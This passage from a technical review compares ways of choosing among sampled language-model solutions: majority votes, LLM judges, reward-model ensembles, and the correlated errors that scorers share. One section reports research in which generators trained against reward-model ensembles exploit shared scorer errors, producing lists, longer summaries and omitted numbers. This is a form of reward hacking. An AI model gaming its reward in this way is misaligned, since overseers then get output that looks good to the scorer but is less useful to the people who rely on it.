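| Majority vote | 63.82 |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04 |
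| Rank-weighted vote, t = 2 to 4 | 70.82–70.95 |

In the rank-weighted vote, the solution ranked j-th out of k gets weight (k − j + 1)^t. With t = 0, this is the ordinary vote. With t = 5 and eight solutions, the first has weight 32,768 and the other seven total 29,008, so the judge's first choice always wins. Intermediate values of t let a high rank offset a small number of votes. Suppose that, in the earlier pool, the judge ranks the two solutions that answer 18 first and third, and the one that answers 9 last. With t = 2, the wrong answer 12 still wins by 103 to 100. With t = 3, 18 wins by 728 to 567.

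The judge's first choice beat the vote on all five question sets, by margins ranging from 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro to 10.6 on MuSR. Grouping the questions by availability shows where the gain came from.

| Availability | Questions | Judge's first choice compared with the vote (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0%, below 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.02 |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.87 |
| Above 62.5%, below 100% | 3,239 | −3.22 |

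The six-point gain in the first row is consistent with the finding that the judge ranks rare correct solutions poorly, because the judge only has to beat the vote, which is almost always wrong on these questions. When availability is below 12.5%, a pool of eight contains less than one correct solution on average, so the correct answer can win the vote only if the wrong ones are scattered. Even a random pick, which would be right up to 12.5% of the time, could beat the vote here, so the gain is little evidence that the judge can recognise correct reasoning.

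Rank AUC also differs from the accuracy of the judge's first choice. Suppose each pool has eight solutions, one of them correct, and the judge ranks the correct one first in 30% of pools and last in the other 70%. Rank AUC would be 0.30, far below the chance level of 0.5, but the judge's first choice would be correct 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

The middle row is much better evidence of skill, because a random pick would do far worse than the vote on those questions. The judge can also find a lone correct solution. In pools of six with exactly one correct solution, its first choice beat the vote by 40.1 points, so it must have been right at least 40% of the time, compared with 17% for a random pick. But many of these pools probably came from questions with higher availability, where the generator happened to produce fewer correct solutions than usual.

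The loss in the last row comes from ignoring the count when the count is nearly always right. It lowered accuracy over the whole set by only about 0.6 points, because fewer questions had such high availability. Naming options in the prompts may have made these questions rarer by spreading the generator's answers. Ordinary sampling could produce more questions with a correct majority and reduce the gain from using the same judge.

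### More samples

The judge's advantage over the vote shrank as the pools grew. With two solutions, its first choice beat the vote by 13.52 points, although a vote between two solutions is no better than a single attempt. The advantage was 0.75 points with 14 solutions and −0.34 with 16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers estimated that judging cost $0.10 per 1,000 additional correct answers with two solutions and $6.28 with 14.

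With 16 solutions to choose from, the judge still picked some correct answers that had lost the vote. In pools where at least one solution but fewer than a quarter were correct, its first choice beat the vote by 20.8 points. In pools with a larger share of correct solutions, it trailed the vote by 8.2 points. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the judge would still have helped if a rule could tell the two kinds of pool apart.

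In pools of 16 solutions generated by Mimo, DeepSeek's first choice beat the vote by much more when the vote did poorly. With reasoning off, DeepSeek's first choice scored 57.73% and the vote 20.28%. With reasoning on, the scores were 64.79% and 61.83%. Pool size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a judge is worth using.

Letting the models discuss their answers did little to protect outvoted ones. In a separate experiment on 2,450 medical questions, each run three times, Ji and colleagues had five copies of DeepSeek answer independently, read one another's answers and evidence, and answer again, after which a judge chose the final answer. This open committee scored 42.20%, compared with 41.06% for a vote among five, and used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common first answer was wrong but another copy had given the correct one, the committee returned the popular wrong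 answer 73.25% of the time.

A second format pooled the evidence without showing which copy had written it, how many copies had given each answer, or which answer each statement supported. It returned the popular wrong answer less often, in 59.61% of these cases, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the committee's, at 41.89%. Making other groups of five discuss for six rounds multiplied the number of tokens used without consistently raising accuracy.

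### When one vote decides

Shu studied close votes rather than rare answers. A model solves a problem seven times, each solution counts as a correct or incorrect vote, and a second model's verdict then replaces one of the votes. The majority is right when at least four votes are correct. Replacing one vote changes the number of correct votes by at most one, so it can change the outcome only when three or four of the original votes are correct.

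With S = 3, the replacement corrects the majority if it removes one of the four wrong votes, which has probability 4/7, and the second model is right. With S = 4, it spoils a correct majority if it removes one of the four correct votes, again with probability 4/7, and the second model is wrong. The change in accuracy on these contested questions is therefore

G = (4/7) · [ P(S = 3) · a₃ − P(S = 4) · (1 − a₄) ]

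where P(S = 3) and P(S = 4) are the shares of contested questions with three and four correct votes, and a₃ and a₄ are the second model's accuracies on them. Shu stresses the two separate accuracies, but the formula simplifies. The second model's accuracy on all contested questions is a = P(S = 3) · a₃ + P(S = 4) · a₄, which gives

G = (4/7) · [ a − P(S = 4) ]

The replacement helps exactly when the second model is right on more of the contested questions than the original majority is.

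| Voting model and task | Second model | Second model's accuracy: all → contested | Majority right on contested | Contested cases | Change on contested (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% → 86% | 44% | 59 of 570 | +24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maths | GPT-4o-mini | 63% → 55% | 75% | 51 of 380 | −11.2 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, programming | GPT-4.1-mini | 87% → 36% | 79% | 14 of 248 | −24.5 |

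The first two rows show the expected results of a strong model helping a weak one and a weak model overruling a strong one. Across all cases, contested or not, the first gained about 2.5 points and the second lost about 1.5. The third row is more surprising, because GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall as a single attempt by the voting model but did far worse on the contested cases. The 14 cases came from only nine programming tasks, too few to tell how often such a drop occurs.

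This rule can't be used in practice, because deciding whether a vote is correct requires the true answer. Shu therefore repeated the maths tests with ordinary answer voting, in which the second model's answer replaces one of the seven. The strong second model still added 15.0 points on questions where the replacement could matter. The loss from the weak one shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9, which was not statistically significant. The first rule counts any wrong verdict against the correct answer, but in an ordinary vote the weak model's wrong answer is usually one that nobody else gave. If four solutions give the correct answer, 18, and the other three each give a different wrong answer, replacing one 18 with a new wrong answer leaves 18 ahead by three votes to one.

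### Correct minorities and correct majorities

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a different kind of scorer and reported its results separately for questions where most solutions were wrong and questions where most were correct. The scorer is a language model that learns to write the reasoning when given the question and the answer. It scores a solution by the average log-probability per token of the solution's reasoning, given the answer the solution reached. Part of the training pushes this score higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones.

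Both the generator and the scorer were versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Korman tested them on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine four given numbers to make a target. Each question had 32 solutions, and the table includes only questions with both correct and wrong ones.

| Task and correct solutions | Questions | Random pick | Vote | Inverse model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
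| Countdown, minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On Countdown, the scorer chose a correct solution on nearly all the questions where correct solutions were a minority, and it almost never rejected a correct majority. But a learned scorer isn't needed there, because a few lines of code can check whether an arithmetic expression reaches the target. On GSM8K, the scorer gained about 27 questions over the vote where correct solutions were a minority and lost about 23 where they were a majority. These changes mostly cancelled, leaving its overall accuracy at 76.5%, against 75.4% for the vote.

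The scorer still chose a wrong solution for most of the GSM8K questions where only a minority of the sampled solutions were correct. Even a scorer of constant skill picks correctly less often when there are more wrong solutions that could get the top score, so this result doesn't show that the scorer was worse at assessing those solutions.

### Rarity or difficulty

In Ji and colleagues' control experiment, the judge always saw two correct and six wrong solutions. It didn't see the other solutions sampled for the question, so the rarity of correct answers can't have affected its rankings directly. The cause must lie in the questions or in the text of the solutions, and the obvious candidate is that questions that rarely get correct solutions are also hard for the judge.

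In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models attempt more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, 64 times each, and defined a question's difficulty by the models' average success rate. The same models then judged solutions one at a time, from sets with four correct and four wrong solutions where possible. On harder questions, the judges accepted fewer of the correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. Because they saw only one solution at a time, the judges couldn't have been following a majority in a pool.

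The judges' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the question themselves and compared their answer with the solution they were judging. On hard questions their own answer was more often wrong, and they then rejected correct solutions that disagreed with it. Such a mistake appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on the hard questions. A judge that works this way will reject an outvoted correct answer whenever it makes the popular mistake itself. On the hard verbal-reasoning questions, the judges' accuracy was below chance, much like that of the lowest group in Ji and colleagues' experiment.

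Zhou and colleagues found that wrong solutions are harder to detect when stronger models write them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. In a sample of the solutions, stronger generators made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and their mistakes more often ran consistently through the whole argument. If a strong generator rarely solves a question, the judge may therefore have to assess persuasive wrong solutions to a question that it can't solve itself.

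A rearrangement test by Ji and colleagues also suggests that their judge relied partly on its own view of the answer. They used 713 pools in which fewer than half the solutions were correct and this time showed the judge the final answers.

| What the judge saw | Rank AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and answers | 0.684 |
| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Reasoning only | 0.655 |
| Answers swapped between solutions | 0.568 |
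| Reasoning swapped between solutions | 0.482 |

The judge did almost as well with the answers alone as with the full solutions. It may have solved the questions itself, although it could also have used how often each answer appeared. Swapping the reasoning removed its advantage over chance, while swapping the answers removed only part of it, so the reasoning affected the ranking when it was present. But on the questions with the lowest availability, swapping either one made no statistically clear difference, so the reasoning there seems to have been of little use to the judge.

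Some rare correct solutions may not deserve a high rank. Ji and colleagues labelled a solution correct if it chose the right option, whatever its reasoning, and they prompted the generator to consider every option in turn. On a question the generator can't solve, the few correct answers may be lucky guesses, and a judge that rightly ranks their reasoning low will have a lower rank AUC. This could explain part of the fall below 0.5, but probably not the similar result on open questions, where guessing the right answer is much harder.

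Other results show that a judge can cope with rare correct answers when the question isn't hard for it. When Mimo answered without reasoning, the vote scored only 20.28%, but DeepSeek picked a correct solution on 57.73% of the questions. In Shu's tests, DeepSeek was as accurate on the problems that split GPT-4o-mini's votes as on the rest. In both cases, the generator found the questions much harder than the judge did. The rarity of correct answers predicts a judge's reliability best when the generator and judge have similar abilities, as when DeepSeek ranks its own solutions.

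A stronger judge isn't always available, and it may not help much. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge brought little additional gain on the hardest maths problems. Both models are now old, but newer judges could hit the same limit on harder questions.

These experiments favour difficulty over rarity as the explanation, but none of them directly measured difficulty for the judge. Ji and colleagues used the success rate of one generator, and Zhou and colleagues used an average over many models. A more direct test would have the judge answer every question on its own many times. It would then compare questions on which the judge's success rate is the same but the generator's differs. If rank AUC no longer rose with availability among those questions, the judge's own ability would explain the decline.

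## Why several scorers can make the same mistake

If a judge rejects a correct solution because it makes the popular mistake itself, an obvious remedy is to use an ensemble, which combines the scores or verdicts of several judges or reward models. This helps when the scorers make different mistakes, because most of them will then be right about any given solution, and combining their scores will cancel the errors of the few that are wrong. Three judges that each err independently on 20% of solutions reach a wrong majority verdict on only 10.4%. If all three are wrong about the same 20%, their majority verdict is also wrong on 20%, which is no better than using one judge.

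Different scorers may make the same mistakes. This matters most when the correct answer is outvoted, because a wrong answer usually becomes popular through a mistake that language models make easily, and most reward models and judges are built from language models.

### Combining the scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores. Taking the minimum is more cautious, since one low score is then enough to sink a solution. A disagreement penalty lies between the two:

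combined score = mean − λ · standard deviation

Here the standard deviation is that of the scorers' scores for one solution, and λ sets how heavily their disagreement counts. A weighted average instead gives some scorers more influence, with weights learned from questions with known answers or estimated another way.

Suppose three scorers give a popular wrong solution 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79, and an unusual correct one 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55.

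| Rule | Popular wrong solution | Unusual correct solution | Picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.80 | correct |
| Median | 0.79 | 0.90 | correct |
| Minimum | 0.78 | 0.55 | wrong |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.62 | wrong |
| Weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.78 | wrong |

Two of the three scorers clearly prefer the correct solution, but its mean score is higher by only 0.01. Any λ above 0.06 reverses the choice, as does giving the third scorer more than 36% of the weight. The minimum and the penalty both work against the correct solution here because the scorers disagree about it. If the scores were the same but the labels were exchanged, both methods would select the correct solution and the mean would not.

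Selecting by the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. If the first scorer had given both solutions 0.50 less, neither its preference between them nor the choice made by the mean would change. But the minimum would be 0.30 for the wrong solution and 0.45 for the correct one, so selecting by the minimum would switch to the correct one. Such shifts are a problem for reward models trained on pairs of responses, because the training loss depends only on score differences, so the level of the scores can vary from question to question.

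### What eight scorers are worth

Let each scorer's error have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two scorers' errors on the same solution. The average of n such errors has variance

σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

which is the variance that a smaller number of independent scorers would give. That number is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, eight scorers count as about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which here is 2.

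The table applies this to the earlier pool of one correct and seven wrong solutions, where a single scorer with normally distributed scores picked the correct one 39% of the time. Each ensemble averages the scores of scorers with that accuracy.

| Scorers | r | Effective number | Correct solution wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 1 | 39% |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | 52% |

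Eight independent scorers would nearly solve the problem of finding a lone correct solution. If their errors were half-correlated, they would pick it only half the time, and adding hundreds more such scorers would raise that by two percentage points.

The formula uses one correlation for all solutions, so it probably overstates how much additional scorers help with outvoted answers. Scorers might make largely separate mistakes on most questions and still all accept the same popular misreading on a few. The average correlation would then be low, but the ensemble would do little better than a single scorer on the questions where the vote fails.

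Judges of mathematics share many errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to the 500 MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their errors had been independent, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more. Some mistakes are harder to spot than others, which makes errors coincide even if the judges have not learned the same bias.

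### Different seeds, common errors

The best-known test of whether varied scorers make better ensembles used reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Each copy's seed determined its initial weights and the sample of text it learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. Two tasks were summarisation and one was assistant dialogue, so none involved the kind of reasoning problems discussed here.

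The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time, both on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Similar test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two reward models will select the same solution.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five. On the Reddit summaries, the choices of a single reward model of the largest size beat the generator's ordinary output 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five such models that shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles'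 errors. A separate language model that had not seen this data also favoured the ensembles with different pretraining on summaries, but on dialogue it found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble. These results support Gleave and Irving's 2022 suspicion that ensembles do poorly when all their members come from one pretrained model.

The choice of combination rule mattered less. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, while taking the minimum did worse overall. More cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller models on Reddit summaries.

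Reward models with different pretraining still shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found these by training generators to maximise the ensemble's scores, which exploits a scorer's mistakes more aggressively than choosing among a few samples does. With the dialogue ensemble, the share of replies in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. Generators trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error but made the summaries less useful. The individual reward models rewarded the same habits, so averaging their scores did not prevent them.

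Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles can detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The members might also all give an unusual correct solution a low score, and their agreement would make the rejection seem justified. The researchers didn't test this, because they looked only for bad outputs with high scores.

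### Why disagreement can't reveal a common error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why the average of an ensemble's scores for a solution may be unreliable even when the scores are close together.

They write each score as the solution's true quality plus an error, after setting aside any constant that a scorer adds to all solutions to a question. In the simplest version, scorer j's error has a part c that all scorers share and a part u_j of its own. If these parts are independent and every u_j has the same variance, then

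variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/n

expected disagreement = (n − 1)/n · Var(u)

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Adding scorers shrinks the individual part of the error but leaves the shared part untouched. The shared part has no effect at all on disagreement, because it moves every score by the same amount. An ensemble can therefore disagree a great deal and have a reliable average, or agree closely and be badly wrong.

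The popular wrong solution above scored 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79. A solution that deserves 0.79 could get these scores if each scorer made a small individual error, but so could one that deserves 0.59 if all three also overrated it by 0.20. No calculation on the scores alone can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds for any pattern of scores, because lowering the true quality and raising the shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. Separating the cases requires outside information, such as a set of answers known to be correct, or an assumption about the form the errors can take.

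Another judge's scores are a poor reference for measuring how much error scorers share. Afrin and Shihab tested four reward models from three model families on 200 prompts and found that the four counted as only about 1.5 independent scorers. They measured each model's errors against the scores of a held-out reward model, because the true quality of the responses was unknown. As they point out, any random error in the reference then appears in every model's measured errors and looks like an error the models share. If four scorers made independent errors with variance σ², and the reference made independent errors of the same size, the measured variance would be 2σ² for each scorer and 1.25σ² for their average. The four would then seem to count as only 2/1.25 = 1.6 independent scorers, even though they shared no error. The reported 1.5 is therefore weak evidence about how much error these reward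 models share.

Two references with unrelated errors would solve this, because noise found in only one cancels when the measurements are multiplied together. Such a pair is hard to find. Two learned references from different families ranked GSM8K solutions somewhat alike, with a rank correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. Researchers can measure the shared error directly on mathematics problems with known answers, but only for test questions.

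### Whether rare correct solutions divide the scorers

Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement would harm outvoted correct answers if scorers disagree more about correct solutions with unpopular answers than about wrong solutions. A solution that uses an unfamiliar method might well divide the scorers, as in the example with 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55. But they might also all give it a low score. Their disagreement would then be small, and no way of combining the scores would get the solution selected. Neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Afrin and Shihab measured which happens more often. A direct test would compare the spread of scores for outvoted correct solutions with that for wrong solutions to the same question whose answers are equally rare.

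Afrin and Shihab compared combination rules on a task where correct solutions were rare. SmolLM2-360M, a very small generator, wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and only about 3% were correct. Five reward models scored the solutions. Afrin and Shihab fitted the learned rules on other problems, then tested six rules on 120 problems, 44 of which had at least one correct solution. The table converts each rule's accuracy into a number of problems.

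| Rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
| --- | --- |
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which estimates the influences that scorers share and corrects for them | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on how the errors vary together | 13 |

Picking at random would have found about four of the 44 correct answers. All six rules did better, but none found even a third of them, and the differences between the mean and the other rules could be due to chance. The minimum didn't do noticeably worse than the mean, so the danger in the three-scorer example didn't show up here. But a test on 120 problems would reveal only a large effect, and the results don't separate correct answers that had lost the vote from those that had won it.

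Using more scorers helped a little. Averaged over all possible choices of members, an ensemble of five reward models selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The larger benefit was that the ensemble overrated the chosen solution less. This fits the theory, because averaging removes individual errors that push one solution's score too high. It also shows that the chosen solution's score can become more accurate without the choice improving much.

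### Weaver's weighted verdicts

Weaver, the combined score that Iyengar tested on MATH and GPQA, has produced some of the largest reported gains over voting. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues built it from 33 openly available reward models and judges (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2026). They call these weak verifiers because each is unreliable at judging correctness. They wanted to give the better verifiers more weight without thousands of labelled solutions.

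Weaver first rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and uses a threshold to turn each into an accept or reject verdict. It then discards verifiers whose verdicts are too one-sided. For example, if between 20% and 80% of the solutions are correct, it drops any verifier that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of them. In one comparison, removing the most one-sided verifiers raised accuracy on GPQA from 52.0% to 72.7%. Weaver uses about 1% of the questions, for which it has known answers, to set the thresholds and estimate π, the share of solutions that are correct.

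The remaining step estimates how accurate each verifier is. Let t_j be the share of correct solutions that verifier j accepts and f_j the share of wrong ones. If two verifiers err independently, the probability that both accept a solution is

P(i and j accept) = π · t_i · t_j + (1 − π) · f_i · f_j

The left side can be counted without knowing which solutions are correct. Weaver does this for every pair of verifiers and searches for the values of t and f that best fit all the counts together. It then combines the verdicts v_j on a solution with Bayes' rule:

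log-odds that it is correct = log[π/(1 − π)] + Σ log[ P(v_j | correct) / P(v_j | wrong) ]

A verifier's acceptance adds a lot to the total if the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions, and close to nothing if it accepts almost everything.

Both formulas assume that, among correct solutions and among wrong ones, one verifier's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Shared errors violate this assumption. Suppose five verifiers each accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so that each acceptance triples the odds that a solution is correct. If one solution in eight is correct and all five verifiers accept a given solution, Weaver's formula multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 7 by 243 and gives a 97% chance that it is correct. If the five always make the same mistakes, their acceptances provide no more evidence than one would, and the chance is 30%.

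Shared errors can also distort the weights. The method treats agreement between verifiers as a sign of accuracy, so two verifiers that often make the same mistake will look more accurate than they are and may gain influence over the result.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between verifiers' scores, which they take as a sign of diversity. But scorers that recognise correct solutions should agree even if their mistakes are independent. If half the solutions are correct, the verdicts of two independent verifiers like those in the example would have a correlation of 0.375. An average near zero suggests that many pairs share little information about correctness, and it doesn't show that the useful verifiers make separate mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves attribute the shrinking benefit of each additional verifier to correlated biases on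 hard questions.

Despite this assumption, Weaver's reported accuracy is far higher than the vote's. The table shows results, in percent, for 100 solutions per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Rule | MATH | GPQA | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Mean of ten highly ranked reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
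| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't report results for outvoted correct answers separately, or how much the verifiers disagreed about them. But we can calculate a lower bound from the totals, because Weaver must have recovered at least as many of these answers as its net gain over the vote. On GPQA, the correct answer was present but didn't win the vote on 33.6% of questions, and Weaver gained 24.7 points, so it must have recovered at least 74% of those answers. Over all four sets, the same calculation gives at least 79%.

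With a smaller generator, Llama 3.1 8B, and verifiers of at most about 8 billion parameters, Weaver scored 70.0% on average and the vote 57.2%, while coverage was 97.4%. These averages guarantee only that Weaver recovered at least 32% of the correct answers that the vote missed. The true share is higher if Weaver also overturned correct majorities. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that Weaver does poorly on a set of olympiad-style problems because so few of the solutions are correct. On 72% of these problems, at most about a tenth of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions were correct.

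The results for the larger generator need independent confirmation. Iyengar's accuracy with Weaver on GPQA was only about 43%, against 72.1% here, possibly because the samples or the version of the score differed. Three of the four sets are also mostly multiple-choice questions, where coverage includes lucky guesses. These figures imply that the rule recovers at least 90% of the lost answers on MMLU-Pro, so it must be selecting many solutions whose reasoning may be poor.

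It is also unclear how much of Weaver's gain comes from its weights. Weaver beats the mean of ten reward models by 18.6 points. In another experiment in the same paper, apparently with different verifiers, it beats a plain average by 2.6 points over the four sets (87.9% against 85.3%). Choosing the right verifiers may therefore matter more than weighting them.

### Many judges, or one judge many times

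Asking one judge for several verdicts is easier than assembling several judges, but it removes a different kind of error. It averages out random variation in the judge's verdicts on a solution, but not a consistent misreading of the question, which affects every verdict.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked the best reward model and the best judge either once or with five different prompts, and compared the results with those of five separate models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

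| Verifiers | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best reward model, asked once | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
| Best reward model, five prompts | 93.2 | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Five best reward models | 95.4 | 64.1 | 87.3 |
| Best judge, asked once | 90.2 | 61.1 | 79.5 |
| Best judge, five prompts | 88.1 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Five best judges | 93.4 | 65.2 | 85.4 |

Five models beat one in every column. Asking the same model five times lowered accuracy on MATH and GPQA and raised it slightly on MMLU-Pro, although the paper describes the average effect as a small gain. The comparison somewhat favours the five models because the researchers picked them for their accuracy, and picking models this way requires labelled questions in practice.

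Iyengar works out when repeated verdicts help. Each solution has some fixed probability that a call to a judge will accept it, and the system accepts the solution if most of k calls do. As k grows, the majority turns every probability above one half into certain acceptance and every probability below one half into certain rejection. Let T_k be the share of correct solutions that the majority of k verdicts accepts, and F_k the share of wrong ones. Repetition lowers the ceiling on accuracy that false acceptances impose exactly when

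F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

that is, when the majority raises the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Suppose a quarter of the solutions to a question are correct, and each call accepts a correct solution 95% of the time. Each call accepts a wrong solution 70% of the time if it is convincing and 30% of the time if it is unconvincing.

| Wrong solutions that are convincing | Ceiling with one verdict | Ceiling with unlimited verdicts |
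| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 43% | 53% |
| 70% | 35% | 32% |

Repeated scoring corrects the occasional mistaken acceptance when most wrong solutions are unconvincing, but when most are convincing, it overturns the occasional correct rejection and the system ends up accepting all of them. The bottom row is more likely when the correct answer is outvoted, because the popular wrong answer accounts for most of the wrong solutions, and these may all contain the same plausible mistake.

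Taking the majority verdict from repeated calls to the same judge can also make an unusual correct solution more likely to be rejected. If each call independently accepts the solution 40% of the time, the majority of five calls accepts it 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 calls only 15%. The accepting verdicts are some evidence for the solution, which averaging would keep but a majority vote discards.

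Iyengar found that, with real judges, taking a majority lowered the ceiling on MATH but not on GPQA. So the benefit has to be measured for each judge and set of questions, by collecting several verdicts on solutions known to be correct or wrong. An average over all wrong solutions could still be misleading, because those that win the vote may be much more convincing than the rest.

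## Overruling the vote only on further evidence

If several scorers can share a mistake, their agreement against the majority is weak evidence. More cautious rules keep the majority answer unless other evidence outweighs the votes. Such a rule has to put the vote count and the other evidence on a common scale, and a badly chosen scale can give good evidence too little weight.

The score-weighted vote illustrates the difficulty. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, justify it with a probability argument that assumes a solution's score equals its chance of being correct. The generator's probability of writing a solution, multiplied by the score, is then the chance that the generator writes it and it is correct. Adding these products for each answer gives how often that answer would appear among correct solutions, not how likely that answer is to be right.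 Suppose that, in the earlier pool of eight, a well-calibrated scorer gives 0.30 to each of the five solutions that answer 12 and 0.60 to each of the two that answer 18. The weighted vote returns 12, by 1.5 to 1.2, although 18 is twice as likely to be right. The count may still add information that the scorer missed, but its proper weight depends on how often majorities of that size are right. The rank-weighted vote of Ji and colleagues has the same problem, since someone has to choose its exponent.

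### The most common winner

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that best-of-N depends on luck for many questions. They had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answer 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. On about 175 of them, best-of-64 was right in 10% to 90% of draws of 64 solutions. If the correct answer wins 45% of such draws and no other answer wins more than 30%, returning the most common winner is safer than relying on one draw.

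Drawing many fresh pools would be expensive, so they resample the one they have. The software scores N solutions, draws m of them at random with replacement, notes the answer of the highest-scored one, and repeats this many times. It then returns the answer that won most often. The generator writes nothing new, and a formula can replace the repetition. If no scores are tied, the solution with the k-th lowest score wins a draw with probability

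(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

because all m picks must come from the lowest k and at least one must be the k-th itself.

In the pool of eight with m = 2, the wrong answer 12 wins 67% of the draws, the correct 18 wins 31%, and 9 wins 2%. With m = 1, every solution is equally likely to win, so the rule is the plain vote. With a very large m, the top-scored solution almost always wins, so the rule is best-of-N. Larger draws therefore give more weight to score and less to count. If the better of the two correct solutions had scored 0.82 instead of 0.78, best-of-N would return 18, but with m = 2, the answer 12 would still win 64% of the draws. The answer 18 would win more often than 12 only if m were at least 5.

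Even m = N is too large to be useful. The top-scored solution then appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins each of them, so the rule always agrees with best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to the square root of N or choose it adaptively, by trying a series of sizes and keeping the one where the winning shares change least from one size to the next. They prove that the estimated shares approach the true ones if m grows without limit but more slowly than N.

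With accurate shares, the method returns the likeliest winner every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Rakhsha and colleagues show this for a question with two possible answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, plus exponentially distributed noise with mean β. If the generator is right with probability p, best-of-N's accuracy in a very large pool is

p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

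and the most common winner is correct exactly when this exceeds one half. With p = 0.25 and β = 0.8, best-of-N is right 54% of the time and the most common winner always is. Raising β to 1 lowers best-of-N only to 48%, but the most common winner is now always wrong. To avoid this, the reward model must multiply the odds of a correct answer by more than (1 − p)/p, which is 3 when a quarter of the solutions are correct and 7 when an eighth are.

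The correct answer is easier to recover when the wrong solutions disagree. The scorer with normally distributed scores picked the one correct solution among eight 39% of the time. If the seven wrong solutions give seven different answers, each wins about 9% of the time, so the correct answer is the most likely to win. If all seven give the same answer, that answer wins 61% of the time, and the method would choose it. The method therefore recovers an outvoted answer only when the reward model scores it highly enough to overcome the count. Otherwise it always fails, even though the reward model alone would sometimes have picked the correct answer.

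The experiments used three generators, two reward models and five sets of 500 questions, with 128 solutions per question. The adaptive version beat best-of-N in 23 of the 30 combinations, tied in two and did worse in five, although the paper reports improvements in 25. The adaptive version also beat the plain vote in all 30, by 0.6 to nearly 15 points, so rescues must have outnumbered regressions every time, but the published accuracies don't show how many there were of either.

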